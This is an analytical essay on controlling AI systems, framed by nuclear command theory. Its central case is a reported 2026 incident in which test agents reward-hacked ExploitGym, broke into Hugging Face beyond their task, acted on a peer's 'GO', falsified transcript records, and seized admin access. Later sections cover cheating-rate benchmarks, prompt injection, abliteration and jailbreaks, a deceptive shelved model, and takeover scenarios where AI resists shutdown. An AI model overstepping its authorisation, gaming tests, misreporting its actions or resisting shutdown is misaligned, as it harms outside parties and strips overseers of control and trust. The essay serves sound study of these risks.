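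The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which a model has to break into a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the data without breaking in. But a published paper about the test led them to believe that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. According to Wijk and colleagues, the attack on Hugging Face seemed to be mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how the data was obtained, so attacking Hugging Face did not improve the agents' scores.

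Agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their task. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes one that hesitated to run unauthorised code there until another agent posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline. It then went ahead as though it had permission. Feaver and Geers worry about a commander who abuses real authority to mislead a crew, but the agent that posted "GO" had no authority to give permission. Other agents refused to take part, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data.

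Agents also tampered with the records of what they had done. In about 7% of the transcripts Wijk and colleagues examined, an agent had made it look as if it ran one command when it had run another. The trials were small, and Greenblatt (2026) writes in a summary of the findings that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, as opposed to the scorer. Even so, a developer that relies on transcripts to reconstruct an accident can't assume they are accurate, just as the investigators at Malmstrom couldn't trust the evidence there.

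### Why it happened

OpenAI traces the behaviour partly to training. During a training run that contributed to the research model behind most of the attack, agents cheated in increasingly elaborate ways, and their rewards reinforced the habit. The test then gave agents a reason to cheat. Of its 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. Some tasks were unintentionally impossible, and the agents rarely gave up.

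OpenAI had also left off many of its usual safeguards to measure the most its models could do. In later tests, a model could be over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when it ran with the instructions and software that surround it in ChatGPT. OpenAI's software for reading agents' reasoning and flagging trouble was not running on these tests either. OpenAI believes the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This may be optimistic, because the company improved its monitoring knowing what had happened.

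The service the agents used to communicate was partly a safety measure, because it let them install software without contacting the public internet directly. But the service had its own internet connection, and because the agents shared the service, it linked tests that OpenAI meant to keep apart. In Sagan's similar example of the B-52 over Thule, a precaution against one failure made another possible.

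Staff also missed several chances to stop the agents:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a security alert led responders to a similar message board in an ExploitGym test. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop.
- On 5 July, after the shared service had failed, responders found that agents had gained administrator access to it. They repaired it, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July. The leaders responsible for the response did not yet understand the significance of the messages.
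- Agents set up a new message board on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity only on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had publicly reported an intrusion.

By then, agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. This sequence fits Sagan's theory well. Somebody in the organisation knew about each warning sign, but the people who could have acted did not connect them.

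OpenAI has since changed who can stop an agent and how fast. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company eventually wants software to stop the activity in severe cases without waiting for a person. This is close to the defensive authority that Feaver and Geers favour, and it is far less dangerous than the nuclear kind because a mistaken shutdown would only lose some work.

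Wijk and colleagues could not check most of OpenAI's explanation, so the account of the causes rests largely on the company's word, though much of that account is unflattering to OpenAI. The company limited their work to agents' behaviour up to 13 July, which excluded its own response and the later intrusion into its research cluster. They had six days on OpenAI's premises, and OpenAI could redact anything not already public. They took no payment but accepted free use of its models. They also admit that, while writing, they considered whether their report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators.

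### A sceptical reading

According to an essay in the Breakthrough Journal, there is little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition. It points out that training had rewarded undetected cheating, and that OpenAI then gave the agents impossible tasks, almost unlimited computing power and a poorly secured sandbox. The essay compares such tests to flights that push a prototype aircraft to its limits, and argues that there is no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercial models with reasonable safeguards. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee, who likewise concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

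Most of this agrees with OpenAI's explanation, and it is a good reason not to treat the incident as typical of ChatGPT. But a model's volition has little bearing on whether its developer controls it. The accidents Sagan describes came from bad incentives, hidden connections and missed warnings, and so did this one. The incident also harmed a company that had not agreed to any part of it, which a test should not do. One of the outside investigators calls it "a major warning shot" in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, published in Planned Obsolescence.

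Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during pre-release testing. Anthropic told Congress that its incidents were best explained by a misconfiguration and were not evidence of misaligned goals, but later withdrew that explanation. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a post by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, describes Dario Amodei as accepting that the company could have handled this better. Blaming a misconfiguration, like blaming an operator, is convenient because it suggests that nothing deeper needs to change.

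### An outside review and a shelved model

In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks from its models. The company had raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned behaviour in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). METR reviewed that part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training.

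They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples the company had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. If the risk is low only because the models have limited capabilities, the reassurance will not last as they improve.

The review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but Jurkovic and colleagues say that it redacted nothing and that their conclusions did not change. Anthropic has since announced, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to its employees' and that METR would publish its results. Sagan thought secrecy made new nuclear programmes less safe because few people could check the work, so this kind of outside inspection is an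 advantage that most nuclear programmes have lacked.

In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

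The decision shows that a developer will sometimes accept a commercial loss to keep an unreliable model off the market. It also shows that, two months after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI still could not be sure that its training would keep a model within its instructions.

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned because he thought AI companies were not being nearly careful enough. *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, another post by Mowshowitz, quotes his view that the problem goes deeper than particular rules or laws and lies in the companies' culture. High-reliability theorists say avoiding accidents requires, among other things, a culture of safety, so if his complaint is fair, they have one less reason for optimism.

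### Do later entrants have weaker control?

Sagan expected newer nuclear states to handle their weapons less safely than older ones. If the same is true of AI, each new developer adds more risk than the last. The best available comparison comes from a public tracker of AI safety tests that the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. One test measures reward hacking, in which a model uses a loophole to get a good score without properly doing the task.

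Results from 25 scenarios ranged from 0.8% to 62.8% of runs:

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic took the top seven places, and that open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst. Some of this is what Sagan would predict. Grok's developer, xAI, dates only from 2023, and Z.ai and Moonshot reached the front rank later than OpenAI did.

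A developer's age is a poor guide to how often its models cheat. Google was a leading AI company before OpenAI existed, but one of its models had the highest cheating rate in the table. Anthropic's models had some of the lowest rates, although the company was founded in 2021, after Google's AI laboratories.

The ranking also changes with the test. Gray Swan measured prompt injection too, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. This is a form of unauthorised use, since a successful attacker can redirect someone else's agent. Google ranked first on this test, with attackers compromising its Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attempts, against 94.3% for an open-weight model from Nvidia. Sagan expected newcomers to do badly partly because they would be poor, but that can't explain Nvidia's result, since the company has plenty of money and expertise.

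Gray Swan (2026) also carries out private evaluations for AI laboratories and developed 12 of the tracker's 17 benchmarks with Nvidia. It says it funds its public tests itself and keeps editorial control. Nvidia's poor results suggest that the partnership did not bias the scores in Nvidia's favour.

Even a low rate of cheating adds up over many runs. If each run were independent, a model that cheats in 0.8% of runs would have a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 runs and would cheat about 80 times in 10,000. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's view that developers should aim for a rate very close to zero, because agents have many chances to cheat each day. The July incident, in which one agent's message led hundreds of others to pool their efforts, suggests that assuming independence is too optimistic.

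Results from other tests differ widely. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites METR's finding that an older Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts on an early version of one programming test. In June the software company Cursor reviewed another Claude model's work on a different test and judged that 63% of its successful answers came from looking up a known solution. Newer models may be better, but a model that rarely cheats on Gray Swan's scenarios could still cheat often on others. AISI uses an AI monitor to look for cheating in its own evaluations and treats its figures as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases.

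Cheating rates also leave out much of what a nuclear command would want to know. They do not measure how much harm a model does when it cheats, or whether its developer would notice and could stop it. A public tracker can't cover models that laboratories keep private, such as the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. A score for an open-weight model describes the version its developer published, and altered versions may behave quite differently.

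### Controlling who uses a model

A developer that hosts its own model can choose when to offer it and to whom. In a reply that Mowshowitz reprints, Amodei says Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. The company also refuses to sell to firms controlled from China, including those that operate through other countries.

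Amodei says that Anthropic sets its biological filters to let very few dangerous requests through, so they also block a significant amount of legitimate research. Competitors advertise that their models are more permissive. Developers therefore face a commercial form of the always/never problem. A developer may relax its filters to keep its customers, much as a government relaxes its nuclear safeguards to keep its deterrent.

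The filters can also fail without anyone noticing. Anthropic disclosed in its August report that it had missed a gap in its filters against chemical and biological misuse for eleven months, and it revised its past assessment of that risk. Developers usually close an account only after some misuse, and the user can try again under another name or switch to a different model. Bans are probably most useful against people who need the best closed models and leave enough traces for a developer to recognise them.

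### Guarding the weights

All of these controls depend on keeping the weights secret. The third version of Anthropic's safety policy requires security against insiders as well as outside hackers. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, also by Mowshowitz, adds that the company recommends the whole industry guard against insiders, including the chief executive. Nuclear commands take a similar precaution when they require several people to act together.

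The policy also refers to the fourth of five security levels defined by RAND, an American research institute. RAND designed that level to resist most operations by the most capable state hackers. But a policy is weak evidence of security. Mowshowitz regards it as a plan that Anthropic can change at any time, and developers have good reason not to publish details that would help a thief. Outsiders therefore know less about the security of companies' model weights than about how often the models cheat.

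AI agents make custody harder because they work inside the developer's systems, as staff do. If a developer has weak control over how its agents behave, it can also lose control over how its models are used. The agents that gained administrator access to OpenAI's research cluster in July were pursuing test scores, but an agent with that kind of access might also be able to reach a model's weights. OpenAI has since quarantined the weights of the research model and is tightening access to others.

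### What ends when a developer releases the weights

OpenAI could respond to the July attack because it had the only authorised copies of the research model. It stopped the tests, isolated the weights and paused its largest training run. It could not have done this with a model whose weights it had already published. A developer's last chance to prevent harm from an open-weight model is before release, which is when OpenAI stopped GPT-6.1 Astra.

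Downloading a model's weights also does not provide all of the developer's controls on its behaviour. The instructions and software around ChatGPT, which made OpenAI's model much less likely to attack infrastructure, are not part of the weights. Someone who downloads a model has to supply their own safeguards or do without them.

People commonly remove the safeguards that come with open-weight models, a practice known as "abliteration". CBS News reports that a search for "abliterated" on Hugging Face's public registry returned more than 8,000 models, though many are probably variants of the same few originals. Peter Garraghan, the founder of the security company Mindgard, says that every open-weight model has an abliterated version.

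In a test that took a week, Mindgard got past the safeguards of Moonshot's open-weight Kimi 2.6 without altering its weights. The model then kept producing dangerous material with little further prompting and set up an assistant with fewer restrictions than its own. Mindgard alerted Moonshot but had received no reply when CBS News published its article. People also get past the safeguards of closed models, but their developers can look for signs of this in their traffic and change the model for everyone.

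Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, says that organisations running an open-weight model themselves want to know that it is reasonably aligned "by default". These organisations take over much of the developer's role, including deciding what an agent may do and when to stop it, usually with fewer staff and less knowledge of how the model was trained. A careful hospital might do this well, but the release of the weights does not require anyone who holds them to try.

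## Whether a developer's control changes the effect of wide access

Anyone who downloads a model decides what it may do, so even a careful developer has little influence over the copies. Better control over behaviour could make wide access safer if models followed their developers' rules wherever they ran. But it could also make wide access more dangerous, because a model that reliably follows instructions is more useful to a malicious user.

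### Lasting limits and obedience to the holder

If a developer trains a model never to help with biological weapons, and nobody can undo that training, a terrorist who obtains the model gets no help from it with making a virus. Limits like this reduce misuse as well as accidents, whoever holds the model.

A developer might instead build a model that reliably does what its current holder wants. Such a model causes few accidents, but it works as well for a terrorist as for a hospital.

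Suppose an attack takes 20 steps and all of them have to go right. A model that carries out each step correctly 90% of the time completes the attack 12% of the time, while one that does so 99% of the time completes it 82% of the time. The same improvement would cut the errors in a hospital's routine work by nine-tenths. Making models follow instructions more reliably therefore reduces accidents but also helps malicious holders.

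No developer has yet shown how to make safeguards last in an open-weight model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) warns that fine-tuning (training a finished model further on new material) can erode the model's safeguards even when the material is harmless and widely used. A hospital that adapts a model to its own records might make it less safe without noticing.

Safeguards that users can remove still have some value. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models a laboratory deciding how to release an AI system useful to both attackers and defenders. Sophisticated attackers can remove the safeguards, but many casual ones will not bother. In Commey's main example, safeguards deter 62% of casual misuse and reduce the benefit to defenders by 13%. With these assumed figures, releasing the weights with safeguards is much better than releasing them without.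 If casual misuse is rare enough, the loss to defenders outweighs the misuse prevented, and releasing the weights without safeguards is better.

If nobody could remove the limits that developers put on their AI, a few companies could decide what everyone's AI would refuse to do. That is close to the domination that OpenAI's founders hoped wide access would prevent.

### Few or many holders, with good or poor control

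The table compares four cases. Good control means here that AI systems do what their holders want.

| Case | Accidents | Deliberate attack | Domination by one holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few holders, good control | Rare | Possible, but there are few suspects and others can threaten them | Most likely, because the leader can rely on its systems |
| Few holders, poor control | Fewer sources, but the strongest systems may be among them | Holders have reason to hesitate before using systems they can't trust | Harder for a holder, though an AI system might escape control and take power |
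| Many holders, good control | Rare for each holder, but they add up | Most likely, unless developers' limits last | Less likely, unless one holder pulls far ahead |
| Many holders, poor control | Most frequent | Many people can try, but their tools often fail them | Less likely, though governments also lose power |

In the RAND report *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) describe eight possible futures that help to fill in these cases. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. They interviewed 26 experts and chose futures that would matter a great deal, whether or not they were likely. The futures are sorted by how many actors lead development and by who gains power. Control over the AI's behaviour is only a background assumption, but it strongly affects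 how the futures turn out.

In the scenario called "The New '90s", few actors have dangerous capabilities and developers have good control of their AI systems. AI is better at finding software flaws than at fixing them, so the US government takes direct charge of development. American systems work as intended, and rivals are more than a year behind. This keeps dangerous capabilities away from most criminals, but the United States decides who shares in the benefits.

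Such a lead could also provoke a war. In the scenario called "Mushroom Cloud Computing", China fears that it will fall behind permanently and takes drastic action, perhaps threatening Taiwan. The danger is similar to that of a preventive attack on a state that is still building nuclear weapons. The stakes may be lower than this scenario suggests. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) argues that building AGI first would not automatically make a country dominant, because its government would still have to turn the technology into wealth and military power at a reasonable cost. But as Pavel and colleagues point out, a government may go to war over what it believes AGI can do, even if the belief is wrong.

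With few holders and poor control, the danger comes from the AI systems themselves. In "The AGI Coup", a handful of companies rush development, and their systems cooperate and become too essential to switch off. Pavel and colleagues do not try to explain how a takeover would happen, and they acknowledge that it requires collusion on a larger scale than researchers have seen. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes a hypothetical American company with two competitors only a month behind it. The company's best model has its own goals and resists shutdown. Having few holders makes it easier for them to agree on safety rules, but it does not ensure that any company can control its model.

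Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compare the dangers of several policies. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international halt to dangerous AI development. They rate the risk of losing control as high both for a single US national project and for the present approach, in which governments regulate private companies lightly. They rate misuse as a lower risk under the national project than under light regulation (low rather than high), but war and lasting authoritarian rule as higher risks (high rather than moderate). These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, but they suggest that limiting dangerous capabilities to fewer actors reduces some dangers and increases others, without solving the problem of control.

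In "The Wild Frontier", another of RAND's futures, many actors hold AGI and control over it is poor. AGI is cheap, and people steal or publish the weights of powerful models. Some holders take risks that others would refuse, and their systems damage important infrastructure. Governments have to deal with criminals, reckless companies and hostile states all at once.

None of the eight futures closely matches a world with many holders and good control. The nearest is one in which democracies lead and several companies build reliable systems, whose wide use helps people defend themselves against computer attacks. But allied governments also keep AGI and the chips needed to build it away from their adversaries, and AI gives neither attackers nor defenders a clear advantage. The good outcome therefore depends on control over the use of AI as well as its behaviour.

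### What if everyone's AI is obedient?

Some AI safety researchers fear that the world could end in disaster even if developers learn to make AI reliably obedient. One version of their argument, from 2024, has four steps:

1. Developers make the first AGI systems obey their owners, because this is easier than giving a system good values of its own and because the owners like power.
2. The first owners do not stop others from building AGI. That would take sabotage and constant surveillance, and it might lead to nuclear war.
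3. More and more people come to own systems that can improve themselves.
4. Eventually one owner tells a system to hide, grow stronger and attack before anyone else does.

The owners are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by attacking, whatever the others do, but all would be better off if nobody attacked. If the first attack is decisive, nobody can punish it. Good control makes an order to attack more dangerous, because the system will carry it out.

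The second and fourth steps are hard to reconcile. If a surprise attack could defeat everyone else, the first owner could probably have used a similar attack to stop its rivals. If the first owner could not do this, a later one facing more rivals should find it harder. A weaker version of the argument survives this objection. An attack might be possible but so bloody that responsible owners refuse to make one, and a later, ruthless owner does.

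The argument also depends on attackers having a large advantage. This may be true in biology but is less obvious elsewhere. An owner who cannot be sure of destroying every rival system faces the same uncertainty as Waltz's nuclear attacker. More holders could even strengthen deterrence, since all the others would have reason to join forces against an aggressor. But they would have to know who the aggressor was and survive the attack.

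AI systems might help their owners avoid such a war by warning them that an attack would end badly, or by finding agreements that people had missed. This would help owners who had misjudged the danger, but it would not stop an owner who understood the danger and attacked anyway.

Given these objections, the argument doesn't convincingly show that disaster is inevitable, but it does show that making AI obedient would not be enough to make wide access safe. A few governments with obedient AI might avoid disaster for some time, as nine states with nuclear weapons have. But the chance of a deliberate attack, like the chance of an accident, rises with the number of holders. Among thousands, there is more likely to be one who orders an attack, even if very few would. If developers could build limits that held no matter who controlled the AI, those limits would block the fourth step.

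### The least careful holder

Poor control raises a different worry, that the most careless person will determine what happens to everyone. The American essayist Scott Alexander illustrated this worry in 2015 with an imaginary history of the atomic bomb. In the 1920s, people who fear that one country will monopolise the bomb invent a version that anyone can build from car parts and send instructions to every household. Because a bomb built even slightly wrong destroys half the world, the world ends within a week.

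Alexander then imagined a race between Dr. Good, who tests an AI system for as long as safety requires, and Dr. Amoral, who does not. Dr. Amoral has the advantage because testing takes time. If Dr. Good publishes each advance, Dr. Amoral can use it before Dr. Good has finished making it safe.

Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, made a similar point to colleagues in a 2016 email. He argued that if AI improved very suddenly, and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with a lot of hardware to build unsafe AI. He thought OpenAI should share less of its science as it came closer to building powerful AI.

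Both arguments depend on how fast AI improves and how hard it is to control. Alexander accepted that openness made sense if progress was slow and control was easy. *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, a reply to his essay, predicted slow progress and argued that early human-level systems would need so many resources, and so much contact with the world, that governments could detect and stop Dr. Amoral. This is plausible for someone training a very large model, but much less so for someone who downloads a finished one and runs it on rented computers.

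Developers can also choose what to share. *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) distinguishes openness about safety techniques from openness about capabilities. Publishing a good way to prevent accidents could make careless holders safer without giving them a more powerful model.

By 2026 Alexander was less worried about openness. He explains in *Open Questions On Open Weights* that he had expected AI to consist of algorithms that could leak, allowing anyone who had them to compete with the leading laboratories. In practice, training the best models takes enormous computing power. Someone who downloads a model can use and alter it but will have trouble building a stronger one, so the least careful holder no longer determines how fast everyone else develops AI.

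Alexander estimates that closed models are about six months ahead of open ones. If developers had their closed models under control, they could use that time to warn others and prepare for what was coming. Defenders would still have better models even after dangerous open ones arrived. But he does not think developers have this control, because nobody yet knows how to align AI, which means giving it the goals its developers intend.

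He now worries more about open weights leading to human misuse than to an AI takeover. But he opposes putting political effort into a ban before anything has gone wrong, because he expects governments to act after a first, fairly small disaster. Most biological terrorists have been incompetent, and the median death toll in the list of attacks he cites is zero. He expects AI to make such attacks twice as effective well before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so the first AI-assisted attacks should do limited harm.

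As Alexander acknowledges, there may be too few attacks to give a warning in time. Suppose AI took six months to go from doubling the effectiveness of an attack to multiplying it by a thousand. If terrorists made one attempt every two years on average, at random times, the chance of any attempt during those six months would be only 22%. At four attempts a year, the chance would be 86%.

The lead may also be much smaller for a particular dangerous capability than for AI in general. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025 scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on practical biological knowledge in pre-release testing. Governments could ban new releases after a disaster, but they could not recall the copies people already had.

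The plan's biggest weakness is that it depends on leading developers controlling their models well. The break-in at Hugging Face came from a research model that no one outside its developer could yet access. Such a developer has a lead, but its most advanced models may be the first to cause harm.

### Copies with and without oversight

A simple calculation with invented figures shows how much one careful developer can achieve. Suppose there are 1,000 copies of a model. Of these, 900 are governed, meaning that someone limits what they may do, watches them and can stop them. Each governed copy has a 0.01% chance of an accident in a year, and each of the 100 ungoverned copies has a 1% chance.

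As with one careless holder among ten, the ungoverned tenth of copies causes most of the accidents, an average of 1 a year out of a total of 1.09. Making every governed copy ten times safer would reduce the total by only 7%, while bringing half of the ungoverned copies up to the governed standard would reduce it by 45%.

The result depends on how many copies are ungoverned:

| Ungoverned copies out of 1,000 | Expected accidents a year | Share from ungoverned copies | Reduction if governed copies become ten times safer |
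|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0% | 90% |
| 10 | 0.20 | 50% | 45% |
| 100 | 1.09 | 92% | 7% |
| 500 | 5.05 | 99% | 1% |

A developer's control over how its model behaves matters a great deal if nearly all copies stay on its own computers. Once even a tenth of the copies are beyond anyone's oversight, further improving the copies it controls makes little difference to the number of accidents. Publishing a model's weights may put many copies beyond oversight.

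However, an accident with a governed copy may do more harm, because governed copies are more likely to be the newest models and to have large amounts of computing power. In the original example, if such an accident did 100 times as much harm as one with an ungoverned copy, governed copies would cause 90% of the expected harm, and making them ten times safer would reduce the total by 81%. The two groups would cause equal harm if a governed accident were about 11 times as bad as an ungoverned one. People who worry mainly about the most advanced systems can therefore reasonably put developers' own control first, while those who worry about frequent, smaller accidents have more reason to focus on ungoverned copies.

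Oversight can also lapse. If 5% of the governed copies became ungoverned, perhaps because fine-tuning had worn away their safeguards and nobody was checking, expected accidents would rise by 41%. Copies may also fail together. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* warns that a flaw in one widely used open model can spread to many products.

Developers sometimes judge a release by its marginal risk, or how much it adds to the danger from models already available. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small increases can build up even if each looks acceptable. If each of 12 releases raised the total risk by 5%, together they would raise it by about 80%. The report also says it is unclear who should be held responsible for a model that somebody has modified to do harm.

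Withholding a model keeps ungoverned copies only from people who cannot get a similar model elsewhere. In Commey's main example, sophisticated attackers take about 1.05 years on average to find a substitute and defenders about 1.43, so withholding delays defenders more. But casual attackers, who have few other sources, gain almost the full capability when a developer releases the weights.

Commey compared four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Immediate release with safeguards was best in 43.6% of them, a head start for defenders followed by release in 31.3%, permanent control by the developer in 18.3%, and release with minimal restrictions in 6.8%. Permanent control was best in 2.5% of the quarter of combinations with the least casual misuse, and in 38.2% of the quarter with the most.

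These shares change a good deal with the range of assumptions and are not probabilities, so the pattern is more useful than the percentages. Withholding is easier to justify when release would add many careless or opportunistic holders, and harder when withholding mainly delays defenders.

### Threats against an AI that nobody controls

The threat of punishment deters only an actor that notices it, has something to lose and can change course. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* argues that a capable AI outside human control might not meet these conditions. Sanctions and lawsuits would do little to deter it. If it had copied itself to many places, destroying a data centre might do it little harm. Governments would also struggle to work out what it wanted, and so what to threaten.

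The paper therefore recommends preparation. Researchers could study such systems on computers with no outside connection, and governments could train response teams in advance. Its sharpest warning is that AI developers train models on public descriptions of how people detect bad behaviour, which could help the models avoid detection.

Threats could even make an attack more likely. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) describes a game in which people either trust an AI system or shut it down first, and the system either cooperates or fights. Suppose cooperation is worth 10 to the system if people trust it and nothing if they shut it down, while fighting is worth 6 on average. The system then does better by fighting if the chance of a shutdown is above 40%.

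This resembles Schelling's fear of surprise attack, where each side may strike because it expects the other to. A threat deters best when the other side believes it will be safe if it behaves well. Some researchers therefore want to ensure that an advanced AI would gain more from cooperation than from conflict. They would need to know what the system values and make promises it had reason to believe. The system would also have to weigh its choices roughly as the game assumes, which nobody can guarantee.

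Poor control affects deterrence between human holders too, because a government that promises not to attack cannot be sure that its own AI agents will keep the promise. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 2% chance that the government will order an attack this year and a 0.1% chance that its agents will attack without orders. If the agents do attack, the rival can be about 95% sure that the government ordered it. If the rival instead puts the chance of an unauthorised attack at 8%, it can be only 20% sure.

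Governments with poor control of their systems could order an attack and blame a malfunction. Retaliating might start a war over an accident, but holding back for fear of punishing a mistake would weaken deterrence. Holding owners responsible for whatever their systems do would remove the need to prove intent and encourage better control, but it works only if someone can identify and punish them.

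Schelling's idea that a risk of losing control can frighten an opponent helps little here, because an agent that has escaped control may attack whether or not the opponent backs down.

### Would the danger make governments hold back?

If poor control of AI threatens everyone, governments might agree to slow down. The RAND paper *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race between the United States and China as a series of games. Both countries' economies grow fastest if they cooperate, but each country does better by sabotaging its rival, whatever the rival does. Powerful new weapons and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike make the rivalry worse. Cooperation becomes possible when Root adds dangers that build up over time, including misuse, loss of control and the spread of AI to others.

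Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, find that a pause can serve a state's own interests if it regards losing control of a superintelligent system as bad enough. They assume, partly from expert surveys, that racing brings a 15% risk of catastrophe. In their model, both states may prefer to pause, both may race, or only the leader may pause while the other tries to catch up. In a fourth case, each would pause if it could trust the other to do the same. A race is most likely when the two are nearly level. A pause becomes easier when winning brings less advantage, so CNAS's doubts about dominance are a reason for some optimism.

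*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is much more pessimistic. If a catastrophe would harm every state equally, whoever caused it, that harm doesn't affect a state's choice between racing and holding back, so each state races for the prize. In this model, greater danger doesn't discourage racing, and it widens the range of conditions in which states race even though they expect to end up worse off.

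A simplified example shows why the models disagree. Suppose victory is worth 1 and a catastrophe is worth −*C* to each state. If both pause, the expected value for each is 0.5. A state that races alone wins unless there is a catastrophe, so if the risk of catastrophe is 15%, its expected value is 0.85 − 0.15*C*. A state therefore does better to keep to a joint pause if *C* is greater than about 2.3.

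Now suppose the rival is already racing. If a second racer adds no further danger, holding back gives −0.15*C* and joining the race gives 0.425 − 0.15*C*. The expected loss from catastrophe is the same either way, so racing is better however large *C* is. But if the second racer adds an independent 15% risk, the total risk rises to about 28%, and holding back is better when *C* is greater than about 2.8. The disagreement is largely about whether one more participant adds to the danger.

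Roussel and colleagues include only two states because so few have the computing power and expertise to compete. A joint pause would be harder to arrange if more states could compete. If nine other participants each had an independent 90% chance of keeping their word, the chance that all nine did would be only 39%.

In this example, better control over behaviour would make any given race less dangerous, but it would also give governments less reason to stay out of one. If it cut the risk of catastrophe from 15% to 2%, a state would prefer a joint pause to racing alone only if *C* was greater than 24.
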